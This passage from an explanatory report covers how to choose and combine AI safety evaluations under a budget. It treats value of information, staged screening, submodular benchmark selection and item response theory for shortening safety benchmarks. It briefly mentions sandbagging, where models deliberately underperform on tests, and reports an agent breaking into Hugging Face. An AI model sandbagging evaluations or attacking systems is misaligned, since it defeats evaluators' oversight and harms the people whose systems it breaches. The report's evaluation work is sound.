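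### What the three tests measure

The case study concerns a malicious actor who uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. In all three tests, the model works on such flaws over many steps in a controlled environment.

| Test | What the model faces | Burden | What the results can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | artificial flaws, with the relevant code pointed out | low setup and running costs | failure is informative, success is only a weak sign of risk |
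| BountyBench | varied tasks from across an attack, in conditions close to an expert's | several systems to set up, more computing | how far the model gets and where it fails |
| CyberGym | a larger and more diverse set of flaws, from discovery to exploitation | apparently the highest | the same skill with more statistical certainty |

HonestCyberEval is useful because it is easier than a real attack. It shows the model where the flaw is, a hint that a real attacker doesn't get, so a model that still can't exploit the flaw will probably not find and exploit one unaided. A model may pass the test and still be harmless in practice, because it might not find the flaw without the hint.

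Mougan and colleagues conclude that each method includes evaluations that no cheaper version of the other two can match, so all three contribute to the frontier. They base this on how the tests work, not on prices or error rates, and present the case as a simplified example. One of the colleagues, Vasilios Mavroudis, also co-wrote HonestCyberEval. A regulator would still have to measure whether all three belong on the frontier for a given model.

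The four criteria also make it hard to say how far apart the tests are, because the gap depends on how each criterion is weighted. Suppose two other tests cost the same, and one scores 9 out of 10 for realism and 4 for rigour, while the other scores 5 and 8. Both average 6.5. The first leads by 7.0 to 6.2 if realism gets 60% of the weight, but the second leads by 6.8 to 6.0 if rigour does. Averages can also hide a fatal defect. A test that scores 10 on three criteria and 0 on specificity averages 7.5, even though it measures the wrong risk.

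Mougan and colleagues therefore argue for a set of metrics, each with its uncertainty, rather than any single metric. They would follow these with a value judgement about whether the remaining differences matter for the risk at hand. Graders who give each test one score also make this judgement, but the score doesn't show how they made it.

### Value of information as the missing number

A team could give each test a single number based on the decision it informs. That number is the *value of information*, the fall in expected loss from seeing the test's result before deciding. Realism, sensitivity, specificity and rigour matter here to the extent that they make the result more useful for the decision.

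Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes a loss of 100. Safeguards prevent that loss but cause a loss of 15 themselves, whether or not the model is dangerous. If the team runs no test, its expected loss is 10 without safeguards and 15 with them, so it releases the model without safeguards.

Now suppose the team can run a test that is right 90% of the time, for dangerous and safe models alike. The possible outcomes have these probabilities:

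| | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model | 9% | 1% |
| Safe model | 9% | 81% |

Half of the positive results come from dangerous models. Releasing the model without safeguards after a positive result would have an expected loss of 50, so the team adds safeguards, at a loss of 15. After a negative result, the chance of danger is about 1.2%, and the team releases the model without safeguards. With the test, the expected loss is 18% × 15 + 1% × 100 = 3.7. The test reduces the expected loss from 10 to 3.7, so it is worth 6.3.

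With a perfect test, the team would guard only the dangerous models, at a cost of 10% × 15 = 1.5, so the test would be worth 8.5. No set of tests can be worth more than that for this decision.

Safeguards pay for themselves once the chance of danger exceeds 15/100, or 15%. A test is worth something only if one of its possible results would take the team across that line. If a test is right with probability *a*, acting on its positive results avoids an expected loss of 10*a* and costs 15 for each positive result, so the test is worth

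10*a* − 15 × (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)) = 22*a* − 13.5,

or zero if this is negative. A test that is right less than about 61% of the time is therefore worth nothing on its own.

A test's worth also depends on how likely the team thought danger was before running it. If the chance of danger is 1%, a positive result from the 90% test raises it to only 8.3%. The team would still release the model without safeguards, so the test is worth nothing. If the chance is 20%, the team would use safeguards by default, and the test is worth 9.1 because a negative result lets the team drop them. This is one reason to score tests separately for each model instead of reusing old scores.

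Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view from practice in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* They advise evaluators to specify which decision depends on a test before building it. In their main example, an official worries that software developers will use AI to attack the infrastructure they work on. These developers already know their target, so the model's ability to research a target from outside is not critical. Even a realistic and rigorous test of that ability would have little value for the official's decision.

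Value of information uses the same units as the costs, so a team can check whether a test is worth buying. But its inputs are hard to estimate. The error rates are probably the hardest, because nobody has a collection of models known to be dangerous or safe on which to check a test. Graders would have to guess them, and would make errors like those of the grant panels. They might still do better by estimating the chance of danger, the losses and the error rates separately than by giving one overall score, as Arkes and Dawes found for separate criteria in grant reviewing.

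The calculation also covers only one decision. A test that doesn't affect this release may still help a regulator or inform decisions about the next model. A provider can't skip an evaluation that the AI Act requires just because the result wouldn't change its plans.

### Tests that are worth more together

A test that is right 60% of the time shows how adding up the worth of individual tests can go wrong. In the original example, a positive result raises the chance of danger from 10% to 14.3%, just below the 15% at which safeguards become worthwhile. No result changes the decision, so the test is worth 0.

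Suppose the team can run two such tests, and that they are *conditionally independent*. This means that among dangerous models, and separately among safe ones, an error in one test doesn't change the chance of an error in the other. Both tests are positive for 36% of dangerous models and 16% of safe ones. These models make up 3.6% + 14.4% = 18% of the total, and a fifth of them are dangerous. Without safeguards they would cost 20 each on average, so the team adds safeguards for 15 and saves 5. Together the two tests are worth 18% × 5 = 0.9, although each is worth 0 alone.

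A knapsack based on individual worths would never select the pair. Suppose each of the two tests uses 1 unit of the budget, and a third test uses 2 units and is right 64% of the time. With a budget of 2 units, the knapsack would choose the third test, worth 0.58 by the formula above, over the pair, worth 0.9. Greedy selection would make the same mistake even if it recalculated the worths after each selection, because neither of the 60% tests adds anything as a first choice.

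Adding more 60% tests raises the total worth unevenly. A third raises it from 0.90 to only 0.97, but a fourth raises it to 1.62. A negative result cancels out a positive one, so with three tests the team needs all three to be positive to justify safeguards, while with four it can accept one negative. Good tests tend to be worth less together than separately. Two conditionally independent 90% tests are worth 6.75 together, although their separate worths add up to 12.6. The case on eleven tables of benchmark scores covers such losses.

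Combining weak tests helps less when their errors are correlated. If the errors of the two 60% tests have correlation *r*, the pair is worth 0.9 − 1.2*r*, which falls to zero at *r* = 0.75. Tests that use the same scaffold could easily share errors, since a fault in the scaffold would make a dangerous model fail both.

A team could still use knapsack selection by entering a promising pair of tests as a single item, with its own cost and value, and not buying either test separately as well. A list of 30 tests has 435 pairs, too many for graders to score one by one. But a team that knows which decision it faces can look for tests that, on their own, fall just short of changing it.

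### Letting a cheap test decide whether to buy an expensive one

In *staged testing*, a team runs a cheap test first and buys a more expensive one only if the result justifies it. Mougan and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a version of HonestCyberEval by default and move to BountyBench or CyberGym if there are signs of higher risk. Testing would continue until the evaluators were confident enough in their risk estimate.

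The European Commission's Code has a similar structure. Providers run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at *trigger points* during a model's life. These can depend on the time elapsed, the computing power used in training, or a change in who has access. Worrying results lead to a broader or deeper assessment, and providers must in any case do a full assessment before the model goes on the market. They don't need independent evaluators if the model scores no higher on light benchmarks than one already accepted as safe and nothing else suggests more risk.

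The laboratories that signed the Code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have committed to describing and justifying their trigger points in their safety frameworks. A framework document from METR (2025) also provides for trigger points for both lighter and full evaluations.

Suppose the 90% test costs 2, in the same units as the losses, and a screen costs 0.2. The screen flags 95% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones. The team can save on testing by staging the two, running the screen first and the 90% test only on flagged models.

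The screen flags 45.5% of models for the 90% test, so testing costs an average of 0.2 + 45.5% × 2 = 1.11 per model. The 90% test gives a positive result for 12.15% of all models, and safeguards for these cost 1.82. Another 1.45% of models are dangerous but pass one of the two stages, which costs 1.45. The expected loss falls from 10 to 3.27, so the plan is worth 6.73, or 5.62 after paying for the tests. Running the 90% test on every model is worth 6.3, or 4.3 after paying for the tests.

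An ordinary knapsack selection fixes every test before any results are in, so it can't represent this plan. Suppose a team has ten such models to test and a budget of 12. If it must decide everything in advance, its best option is to screen all ten and run the 90% test on five chosen blindly, which is worth 47. If it waits for the screening results and runs the 90% test on up to five flagged models, the expected worth rises to about 64 with the same budget and tests. That figure allows for the 27% chance that the screen flags more than five models, in which case the team adds safeguards to the flagged models it has no budget left to test.

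A team can include staging in the knapsack by making each item a whole plan instead of a single test. For each risk, it would list a few plans, such as the screen alone, the 90% test alone, and the screen followed by the 90% test for flagged models, and choose at most one. The cost of a staged plan is uncertain, though. A team with one model and a strict budget must reserve the full 2.2, and it benefits from a clean screen only if it can still spend the remaining 2 on something else. Staging also takes longer, because the second test can't start until the first ends. In a two-week window, METR's time-horizon test could leave no time for a second stage.

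At these prices, the screen must also clear more than one model in ten to save money. HonestCyberEval may no longer clear that many of the leading models. In July 2026, Soares reports, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A screen that points out an artificial flaw would probably flag models of that strength every time, and would be more useful for smaller models.

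### What a missed danger costs

The staged plan in the example does better on average, but it misses more dangerous models. The team adds safeguards only if both tests flag a model, and the probability that both flag a dangerous one is 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5%. The plan therefore misses 14.5% of dangerous models, compared with 10% for the 90% test alone. It still does better on average because it puts unnecessary safeguards on far fewer safe models and spends less on testing. A regulator might reasonably refuse to accept more missed dangerous models in exchange for these savings. Mougan and colleagues note that EU law also contains a precautionary principle, which supports continued testing until the evaluators have adequate confidence.

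Each false negative in the screen causes a loss of 100, fifty times the price of the skipped test. When the screen misses 5% of dangerous models, one model in 200 is a false negative, for an expected loss of 0.5 per model. If the screen missed 40%, the expected loss would be 4 per model, and the staged plan would be worth only 3.0 after costs. Above a miss rate of about 23%, the team would do better to skip the screen and run the 90% test on every model.

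A model may fail an easy test because it lacks the skill, because the scaffold is broken, because it refuses the task, or because it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The European Commission's Code requires providers to minimise the risk of sandbagging and of drawing out less than the model can do in full evaluations, but the lighter tests at trigger points don't have to meet those standards. If a lighter test misses a danger during development, the full assessment before release may still find it, but the developer may have used the model internally for months by then. A team that relies on lighter tests should therefore spend some of the savings on checking negative results, for instance by reading transcripts of the failures and running the full test on a random sample of models that failed the lighter one.

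## Eleven tables of benchmark scores: choosing tests that overlap

In the six-test example, the best set was B, C and D, worth 83. C is a set of cyber agent tasks and D a set of autonomy agent tasks, so both need a model that can write code and work through many steps. Suppose they *overlap*, meaning that they give the evaluator some of the same information, and are worth 45 together instead of 65. The set B, C, D is then worth only 63, and the best set is A, B, D, E, worth 81. A team that added up what each test is worth separately would still choose B, C, D and lose 18 without noticing. Because B, C, D was ahead by only 2, any overlap above 2 would change the best set.

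With a single overlapping pair, the team can still use the dynamic-programming table. The team solves the problem three times and keeps the set with the highest total worth. The best total is 81 without C, 76 without D, and 63 with both, counting C and D as worth 45 together. With many overlapping pairs, the number of cases grows too fast to solve each one. The team also needs to know how much each pair overlaps, and graders can't score hundreds of pairs.

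### Counting overlap in software tests

Software engineers can measure overlap directly. After changing a program, they rerun *regression tests* to check that nothing has broken, but they often don't have time to run them all. In Alspaugh and colleagues' experiments with knapsack solvers, ignoring overlap did at most moderate harm.

Ignoring overlap did far more harm in a larger program. *Coverage-Based Reduction of Test Execution Time* (Bach, Andrzejak and Pannemans, 2017) studied SAP's database HANA, whose tests would take 252 hours to run one after another. It valued tests by how many lines of code they execute. In one comparison, greedy selection that ignored overlap needed 108 hours of tests to cover 90% of the lines that the full suite covers. It needed only 24 hours when it counted only lines that earlier picks had not covered. Ignoring overlap was about as bad as shuffling the tests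 at random, because 80% of the test suites ran the same fifth of the covered lines.

Bach and colleagues did not check whether covering more lines finds more bugs. They also warn that a selection can leave out the test that would have found a fault.

### Predicting the tests that a team doesn't run

Earlier models' scores can show how much AI tests overlap, much as shared lines of code do for software tests. If models that do well on one test nearly always do well on another, a team that has run the first can predict the result of the second. *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, by Alex Smola of Boson AI, uses this idea to choose benchmarks. The current version withdraws the selection rule that an earlier version recommended, because the rule's apparent advantage came from rounding errors in a tie.

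Smola built eleven tables of public scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. One has the scores of 5,452 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Another covers 56 tasks from MTEB, a benchmark for models that turn text into numbers for uses such as search. A third merges nine leaderboards.

The columns in these tables are highly redundant. A *principal component* is a weighted sum of the columns that captures as much as possible of the variation between models that earlier components missed. Two components account for 90% of the variance in the MMLU table, so two numbers per model summarize most of the variation in scores across its 57 subjects. Reaching 90% takes six components for the MTEB table and eight for the merged table.

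For each experiment, Smola set aside about a tenth of the models in a table. The other models supplied the correlations between benchmarks, and a selection rule used these to pick a few benchmarks. Smola then predicted the held-out models' scores on the remaining benchmarks with a linear formula and compared the predictions with the real scores. Each table went through 50 such splits. If *z* is a score measured from the average of the earlier models, in standard deviations, and *ẑ* is its prediction, the measure of success is

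*R*² = 1 − Σ(*z* − *ẑ*)² / Σ*z*².

An *R*² of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means they are worse.

### Diminishing returns in a small table

An invented table of correlations between five safety tests shows how the selection works:

| | V | L | Q | H | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V: virology questions | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
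| L: laboratory questions | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Q: cyber questions | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| H: hacking tasks | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| S: sabotage test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rule that Smola recommends is *facility location*. Its name comes from the problem of placing a few warehouses so that every customer is near one. Each test on the list, whether or not the team runs it, gets credit for its correlation with the most similar test in the chosen set *A*:

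*F*(*A*) = Σⱼ max{ *rᵢⱼ* : *i* in *A* },

where *rᵢⱼ* is the correlation between tests *i* and *j*, and negative correlations count as zero. A test that the team runs gets a credit of 1.

Choosing V alone gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0 = 2.6, the highest total for any single test. L alone would give 2.4. Once V is in the set, though, L raises only its own credit, from 0.9 to 1, so it adds just 0.1. This is an example of *diminishing returns*, or *submodularity*. If *A* is contained in a larger set *B*, and *t* is a test outside both, then

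*F*(*A* + *t*) − *F*(*A*) ≥ *F*(*B* + *t*) − *F*(*B*).

Facility location always has this property because a larger set already gives every test at least as much credit, which leaves less for a new test to add.

For the second pick, S adds 1, while Q and H each add 1.1. Q and H tie because each is the best stand-in for the other and neither helps with the remaining tests. Smola breaks such ties with a second rule, *explained variance*, which uses all the chosen tests together to predict each of the others:

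*EV*(*A*) = Σⱼ *R*²(*j* | *A*),

where *R*²(*j* | *A*) is the share of the variance in test *j* that the best linear prediction from *A* explains. With one chosen test, the share is the squared correlation. With two chosen tests *i* and *k*, it is

(*rᵢⱼ*² + *rₖⱼ*² − 2*rᵢⱼrₖⱼrᵢₖ*) / (1 − *rᵢₖ*²).

V and H together explain (0.16 + 0.64 − 0.192)/0.91 = 67% of the variance in Q, compared with 64% for H alone. They also explain 82% of the variance in L and none in S. Adding 1 each for V and H themselves brings the total explained variance to 3.48. The total for V and Q would be 3.45, so the team picks H.

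If the correlations are right, a higher explained variance for a given number of tests always means a higher *R*² on the tests left out. But explained variance doesn't always have diminishing returns, because a test that explains little alone can explain more when combined with another, as with the weak tests in the EU case. In Smola's four main tables, 10% to 14% of the gains from adding a test grew after another test was picked. Facility location misses these combined effects, but it uses only one correlation at a time, so errors in the table affect it less.

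### How far greedy selection can fall short

When all tests cost the same, the team can run *k* of them, and returns diminish, greedy selection always reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or 63%, of the best possible value. To see why, let *S* be the tests chosen so far and OPT the value of the best set of *k* tests. Adding that whole set to *S* would bring the total to at least OPT. Because of diminishing returns, the separate gains of its *k* tests add up to at least OPT − *F*(*S*), so at least one of them adds (OPT − *F*(*S*))/*k* or more, and the greedy choice adds at least as much.

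Each pick therefore closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap. After *k* picks, the gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ of OPT, which is less than 1/*e*, or about 37%. With five picks, the limit is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the guarantee rises from 63% to 67% of OPT.

When costs differ, the team picks the test with the largest gain per dollar each time, then compares the result with the best affordable single test. Smola cites a guarantee of half of 1 − 1/*e*, about 32%, for this method. Tang, Tang and colleagues (2020) raised the guarantee to 40.5% in *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint*, and also repaired the proof of a widely quoted figure of 39.3%. Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026) proved a guarantee of 42.9% in *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β*. They also constructed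 examples that come arbitrarily close to this figure, which shows that no higher guarantee is possible for this method. When tests don't overlap, the method guarantees 50%.

In the worst case that Baliga and colleagues found, the best set contains two large tests that each cost about 46% of the budget. There are also many cheap tests, each repeating a little of what the other tests measure at a slightly better price. Greedy selection keeps adding cheap tests until neither large one fits. Something similar could happen to a team choosing from many cheap question sets and two expensive suites of agent tasks. If no test costs more than a tenth of the budget, greedy selection alone guarantees 59% of the best set's value.

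When the next-best test doesn't fit the remaining budget, the team should skip it and continue down the list. If the team stops there instead, the guarantee falls to 35.8%.

A slightly longer procedure guarantees at least half of the best possible value. It takes the greedy set at every stage, adds the best single test that still fits, and keeps the best of the resulting sets (*"Bring Your Own Greedy"+Max*, 2019). Tang and colleagues mention another method that tries many small starting sets and restores the full 63% guarantee. They consider it too slow for large problems because its work grows with the fifth power of the number of tests, but 30 tests would require only about 24 million set values, which a computer can calculate quickly. Exact methods also exist, such as the branch-and-bound solver in *An Exact Solver for Maximizing a Submodular Function* (Münch and Raach, 2025).

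Greedy selection usually does much better than its guarantee. When Smola chose three benchmarks from each of the four main tables, greedy facility location reached at least 96% of the best possible value in every split. But this value is calculated from estimated correlations, so if those are wrong, even the best set can predict badly.

### When the predictions worked

The table below gives the average *R*² on held-out models after choosing five benchmarks:

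| Score table | Models | Benchmarks | Cells filled | Facility location | Explained variance | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5,452 | 57 | 100% | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.890 |
| MTEB | 263 | 56 | 77% | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.744 |
| Merged | 118 | 114 | 31% | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.563 |
| BenchPress | 83 | 49 | 34% | 0.053 | −0.085 | 0.120 |

Across all eleven tables, facility location was never significantly worse than random choice and was significantly better in half of the 32 comparisons. Explained variance was sometimes significantly better than facility location, but by 0.005 at most.

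The advantage over random choice is small on MMLU because almost any five subjects measure the same few underlying abilities. Careful selection matters more when the budget is very small. With only one MMLU subject, facility location reached 0.860 and random choice reached 0.751.

It also matters more when costs differ. MMLU subjects have between 100 and 1,534 questions, and Smola used the number of questions as each subject's cost. With a budget of 1% of all the questions, cost-aware facility location reached an *R*² of 0.836 and random choice 0.707. Cost-blind selection, which ranks subjects without considering cost and then skips any that don't fit the budget, reached only 0.373.

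One per cent of the MMLU questions is 140, enough for only one small subject. The first subjects on the list that ignores size, such as professional psychology, predict scores on many others well but are too large for this budget. The method therefore probably chose a small mathematics subject from further down. Facility location had listed such subjects because the earlier picks predicted them badly, and on their own they predict the rest poorly. A team whose budget shrinks after planning could make the same mistake by running whichever tests on the old list still fit.

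Choosing the subjects with the fewest questions first was also hard to beat. It did slightly better than cost-aware facility location at three of the seven budgets Smola tried, and worse at the other four. That comparison counted only the questions in each subject. When Smola added a fixed charge of 173 questions per subject, choosing the smallest first did worse at all but one of the budgets large enough to include any subject. Safety tests take a lot of work to set up whatever their size, such as the person-week Kapoor and colleagues needed for one benchmark, so a team shouldn't fill its budget with small tests just because each has few questions.

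The number of questions in a benchmark can also be a poor measure of its cost. In HELM Lite, another of the eleven tables, the question count had almost no relation to the number of tokens a benchmark used.

### When the table is too sparse

BenchPress collects scores from papers and developers' documents, and two-thirds of its cells are empty. For five benchmarks chosen by explained variance, the estimated correlations implied an *R*² of 0.756. The actual *R*² was −0.085, so the predictions were worse than guessing the average. On MMLU, the implied *R*² was 0.921 and the actual *R*² was 0.920. No selection rule did significantly better than random choice on BenchPress.

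The correlations caused this, because too few models had scores on the same pairs of benchmarks to estimate them well. Smola found the same problem in the merged table. When he estimated its correlations from a tenth of the models instead of nine tenths, the *R*² of facility location fell from 0.614 to 0.137, about the same as for random choice.

A table of dangerous-capability results would probably look more like BenchPress than like MMLU, because developers run different tests on different models, with different scaffolds and token limits, and don't publish every score. A team with such a table should check its predictions on models left out of the calculation before using them to cancel any test. It could also ask graders how much the tests overlap, but their answers would contain errors like those in their other scores.

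### A test that resembles no other

None of the eleven tables is a collection of dangerous-capability tests. Smola wants predictions that are accurate on average over all the benchmarks, whereas a safety team can tolerate many small errors but may be unable to tolerate missing one severe danger.

In the invented table, the sabotage test S is unrelated to the other four. With room for two tests, both rules choose V and H and leave S out. This set scores fairly well under facility location, at 3.7 out of a possible 5, but the team learns nothing about sabotage, which S may be the only test able to detect.

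With room for a third test, the team would buy S, because it always adds exactly 1, while the gains from the other tests shrink as the set grows. S is most likely to be left out when it is expensive. After V and H, the cyber questions add 0.2, so cost-aware selection prefers them to S if S costs more than five times as much. In a longer list, one general test may stand in for dozens of others, and the team would choose S later.

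One of the rules that Smola rejects would choose S second. It adds the test that the chosen ones predict worst, which maximises the *entropy*, or joint uncertainty, of the chosen scores. It did worse than facility location because an unusual benchmark predicts the others poorly, but a safety team has more reason to want unusual tests. However, the rule can't distinguish a new danger from a faulty score. When Smola simulated leaked answers by raising 30% of the models' scores on one MTEB task, the entropy rule chose that task among its first five in 90% of the runs, while facility location never did.

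Past scores are even less useful when every earlier model has failed a test. All the scores in that test's column are then the same, so its correlation with other columns can't be calculated. This will often happen with tests for new dangerous capabilities, since they are meant to detect the first model that succeeds.

A high correlation can also mislead if the new model doesn't follow the pattern. Smola held out each MTEB developer's models in turn and predicted their scores from the other developers' models. The *R*² ranged from 0.868 for one developer to 0.318 for another. Predictions of safety scores could fail similarly if a developer trained a model heavily on one kind of material. The model's cyber skills, for example, might be far greater than its other scores suggest, and a team that predicted its cyber score instead of measuring it would underestimate them.

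### Severity weights and compulsory tests

A team can count some tests more than others by giving each test *j* a weight *hⱼ* for the severity of the harm it concerns:

*F*(*A*) = Σⱼ *hⱼ* · max{ *rᵢⱼ* : *i* in *A* }.

This version still has diminishing returns, so the guarantees apply. In the invented table, if the others keep a weight of 1, S becomes the second pick when its weight is above 1.1 and the first pick when it is above 2.6.

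Existing benchmarks offer little help in setting the weights. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels on principled grounds, such as earlier research or industry standards. They recommend measuring risk as severity multiplied by likelihood, as safety engineers do. For a danger that has never occurred, both numbers would be guesses, so a team should check whether its selection changes when it doubles or halves the weights.

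Even with weights, the team may replace a severe test with a stand-in. Giving the virology questions a high weight also raises the value of the laboratory questions, because the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.9. But if the team uses laboratory scores to predict virology scores, the errors have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.81) = 0.44 times that of the virology scores across models. That may be too large to judge whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

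The team can make such a test compulsory. It buys the compulsory tests first, subtracts their cost from the budget, and then selects from the remaining tests, counting only what each adds to the compulsory set. Smola notes that facility location keeps its diminishing returns when a selection starts from a fixed set.

In the six-test example with overlap, the best set is worth 81. If C is compulsory, the best set is A, B, C, E, worth 76, so the requirement lowers the total by 5. If the human trial F is compulsory, only A fits in the remaining budget and the total is 65, a loss of 16. These losses are calculated from the graders' scores, so they are accurate only if the graders were right. An organisation that makes a test compulsory has usually decided that it doesn't trust the scores for that danger. Calculating the loss is still useful, especially when several compulsory tests overlap and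 one of them could be dropped.

### Dangers that no test on the list covers

Neither weights nor compulsory tests help with a danger that is missing from the list. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks, or 81%, cover only known risks defined in advance, for example with fixed jailbreak prompts. Another 33 search for new forms of anticipated risks. Five cover problems documented elsewhere that safety tests usually overlook, such as failures on unfamiliar data. Only two look for entirely unforeseen behaviour, so even a perfect selection from these benchmarks would mostly test for risks that their designers expected.

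In a similar test, Smola hid a whole group of related benchmarks during selection. On the MTEB and merged tables, the chosen benchmarks predicted the hidden group no better than a random set did. They did better on MMLU and a closely related table, where one general ability links all the groups. The result suggests that a team can't rely on a well-chosen set of familiar tests to reveal a new kind of danger.

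On MTEB, predictions of the group's scores improved when the selection rule could use earlier models' scores on that group, even though the rule still couldn't choose any of the group's benchmarks. When someone builds a test for a new danger, running it on a few older models would therefore help the team judge which existing tests, if any, can stand in for it.

Until such a test exists, the team can reserve part of its budget for open-ended searches, such as programs that keep varying prompts or experiments in which several models interact. Graders will struggle to score the worth of these searches because nobody knows what they might find, but the team can use the knapsack table to see how much a reserve lowers the worth of the best set of tests. In the six-test example with overlap, reserving $5,000 lowers it from 81 to 76, and reserving $15,000 lowers it to 63.

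## Eight safety benchmarks and 192 models: shorter tests and models that react

The questions within a single test overlap, just as whole tests do, so a team can often drop most of the questions and still predict the full score. The shortened test then uses less of the knapsack's budget. *Item response theory*, a method from human exams, helps choose which questions to keep. It estimates how hard each question is and how well the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones.

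Two studies have applied item response theory to safety benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested 192 chat models on 5,255 questions from eight benchmarks. Two of its four authors work at AISI. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) used six benchmarks, each with results from 29 to 82 models.

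### Difficulty, discrimination and information

Item response theory gives each model a level *θ* and each question two numbers. The *difficulty* *b* is the level at which a model has an even chance of passing. The *discrimination* *a* measures how sharply that chance rises around *b*. The probability of passing is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

A model passes a question on a safety benchmark by giving the response that the benchmark rewards, usually a refusal of a harmful request. The formula gives an S-shaped *logistic curve* when plotted against *θ*. If a question has difficulty 1, a model at level 1 passes half the time. A model at level 2 passes 88% of the time if the discrimination is 2, and 73% if it is 1.

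The *information* that a question gives about a model at level *θ* is

*I* = *a*² · *P*(1 − *P*).

A question with discrimination 2 and a pass probability of 0.5 gives 4 × 0.25 = 1.0. One with discrimination 1 and a pass probability of 0.9 gives 1 × 0.09 = 0.09, about an eleventh as much, partly because the evaluator could already be fairly sure the model would pass.

One selection rule is to choose the questions that give the most information per dollar. Suppose an expert has to grade the first question for $10, while a program grades the second for 50 cents. The first gives 0.10 units of information per dollar and the second gives 0.18, so the second is the better choice.

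If a model's answers are independent given its level, the total information from a set of questions is the sum of the information from each one. Choosing questions for a model of known level is therefore a true knapsack problem, while choosing whole tests usually isn't, because their values don't simply add. Precision still has diminishing returns, because the standard error of the estimated level is about one over the square root of the total information.

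The team doesn't know a new model's level in advance. In *adaptive testing*, the team updates its estimate of the level after each answer, then asks the question that is most informative at the new estimate. Suppose every available question has discrimination 2, and the team starts by assuming that the model is average, at level 0. The most informative first question has difficulty 0. If the model passes, the estimate rises to about 0.5, and the team asks a question of difficulty 0.5 next. If the model fails that one, the estimate falls to about 0.2.

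### Three traits behind eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first asked how many different things the eight benchmarks measure. They estimated each model's level on each benchmark and looked for a few hidden traits that would explain the correlations between benchmarks, using the 134 models with complete scores. One trait explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69%, and three 77%.

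Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the main trait *refusal strictness*. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two lists of harmful requests, correlate at 0.89, so the team learns little more from running both than from running one. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful, correlates at about −0.7 with each of them. The other two traits are truthfulness and a less clearly defined one called contextual harm. One statistical criterion supports only two traits, and the researchers treat "at least two" as the firm conclusion.

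A model that refuses more requests of every kind therefore scores better on HarmBench and worse on OR-Bench-Hard, and an average of the two hides the change. This can also happen within one benchmark. Ai2, a research institute, found that WildJailbreak's harmful prompts are more closely tied to safety and its harmless prompts to general reasoning.

Averaging opposed scores also makes the combined score harder to predict. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ranked models by 25 random questions, their ranking had a correlation of 0.65 with the ranking from the plain average of all eight benchmarks. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard before averaging raised the correlation to 0.82, a bigger improvement than any method of choosing questions achieved. This is a good reason for a team to decide what its combined score should measure before shortening the test.

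### How few questions were enough

To test the short versions, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose questions using three quarters of the models and predicted the other models' full results. Three fixed tests of 25 questions, one for each trait, ranked the held-out models much as the full benchmarks did, with correlations of 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. Random sets of the same size reached 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87, so careful selection mattered a lot only for truthfulness.

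Adaptive testing needed even fewer questions. About ten reproduced the rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94, which cuts the number of questions by 97–99%. With 50 questions, random selection predicted scores at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

Spagliardi and colleagues looked for the number of adaptive questions at which the ranking of ten held-out models reached a correlation of 0.90 with the full ranking:

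| Benchmark | Questions | Models | Adaptive questions needed | Correlation with as many random questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 82 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 77 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 77 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 77 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 1,273 | 29 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 29 | over 3,000 | 0.97 (at 3,000) |

Adaptive testing saved at least 80% wherever it reached the target. The saving for AIR-Bench was 99.7% in an earlier ICML 2026 abstract by Spagliardi and colleagues, and is 99.9% in the September version. The saving was 94% for WMDP (Bio), which tests knowledge of biology relevant to weapons and is the closest of the six to a dangerous-capability test.

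On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 questions, while adaptive selection had not reached it with 3,000. The small number of models may be part of the reason. Spagliardi and colleagues set aside ten of the 29 models, which left 19 for estimating the difficulty and discrimination of more than 11,000 questions. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran 18,000 simulated conditions and found that some widely used estimation tools give unreliable results for questions and rankings when the models are few or unusually distributed. According to *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), such tools recover the questions' parameters poorly with 30 test-takers.

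The optimizer's curse also applies to selecting questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and picked the 25 AdvBench questions with the highest estimated discrimination in one half. In the other half, those questions kept only 28% of that discrimination. Pulling the estimates towards typical values, as Smith and Winkler recommend for scores, raised the share to 68%.

### What the saving buys

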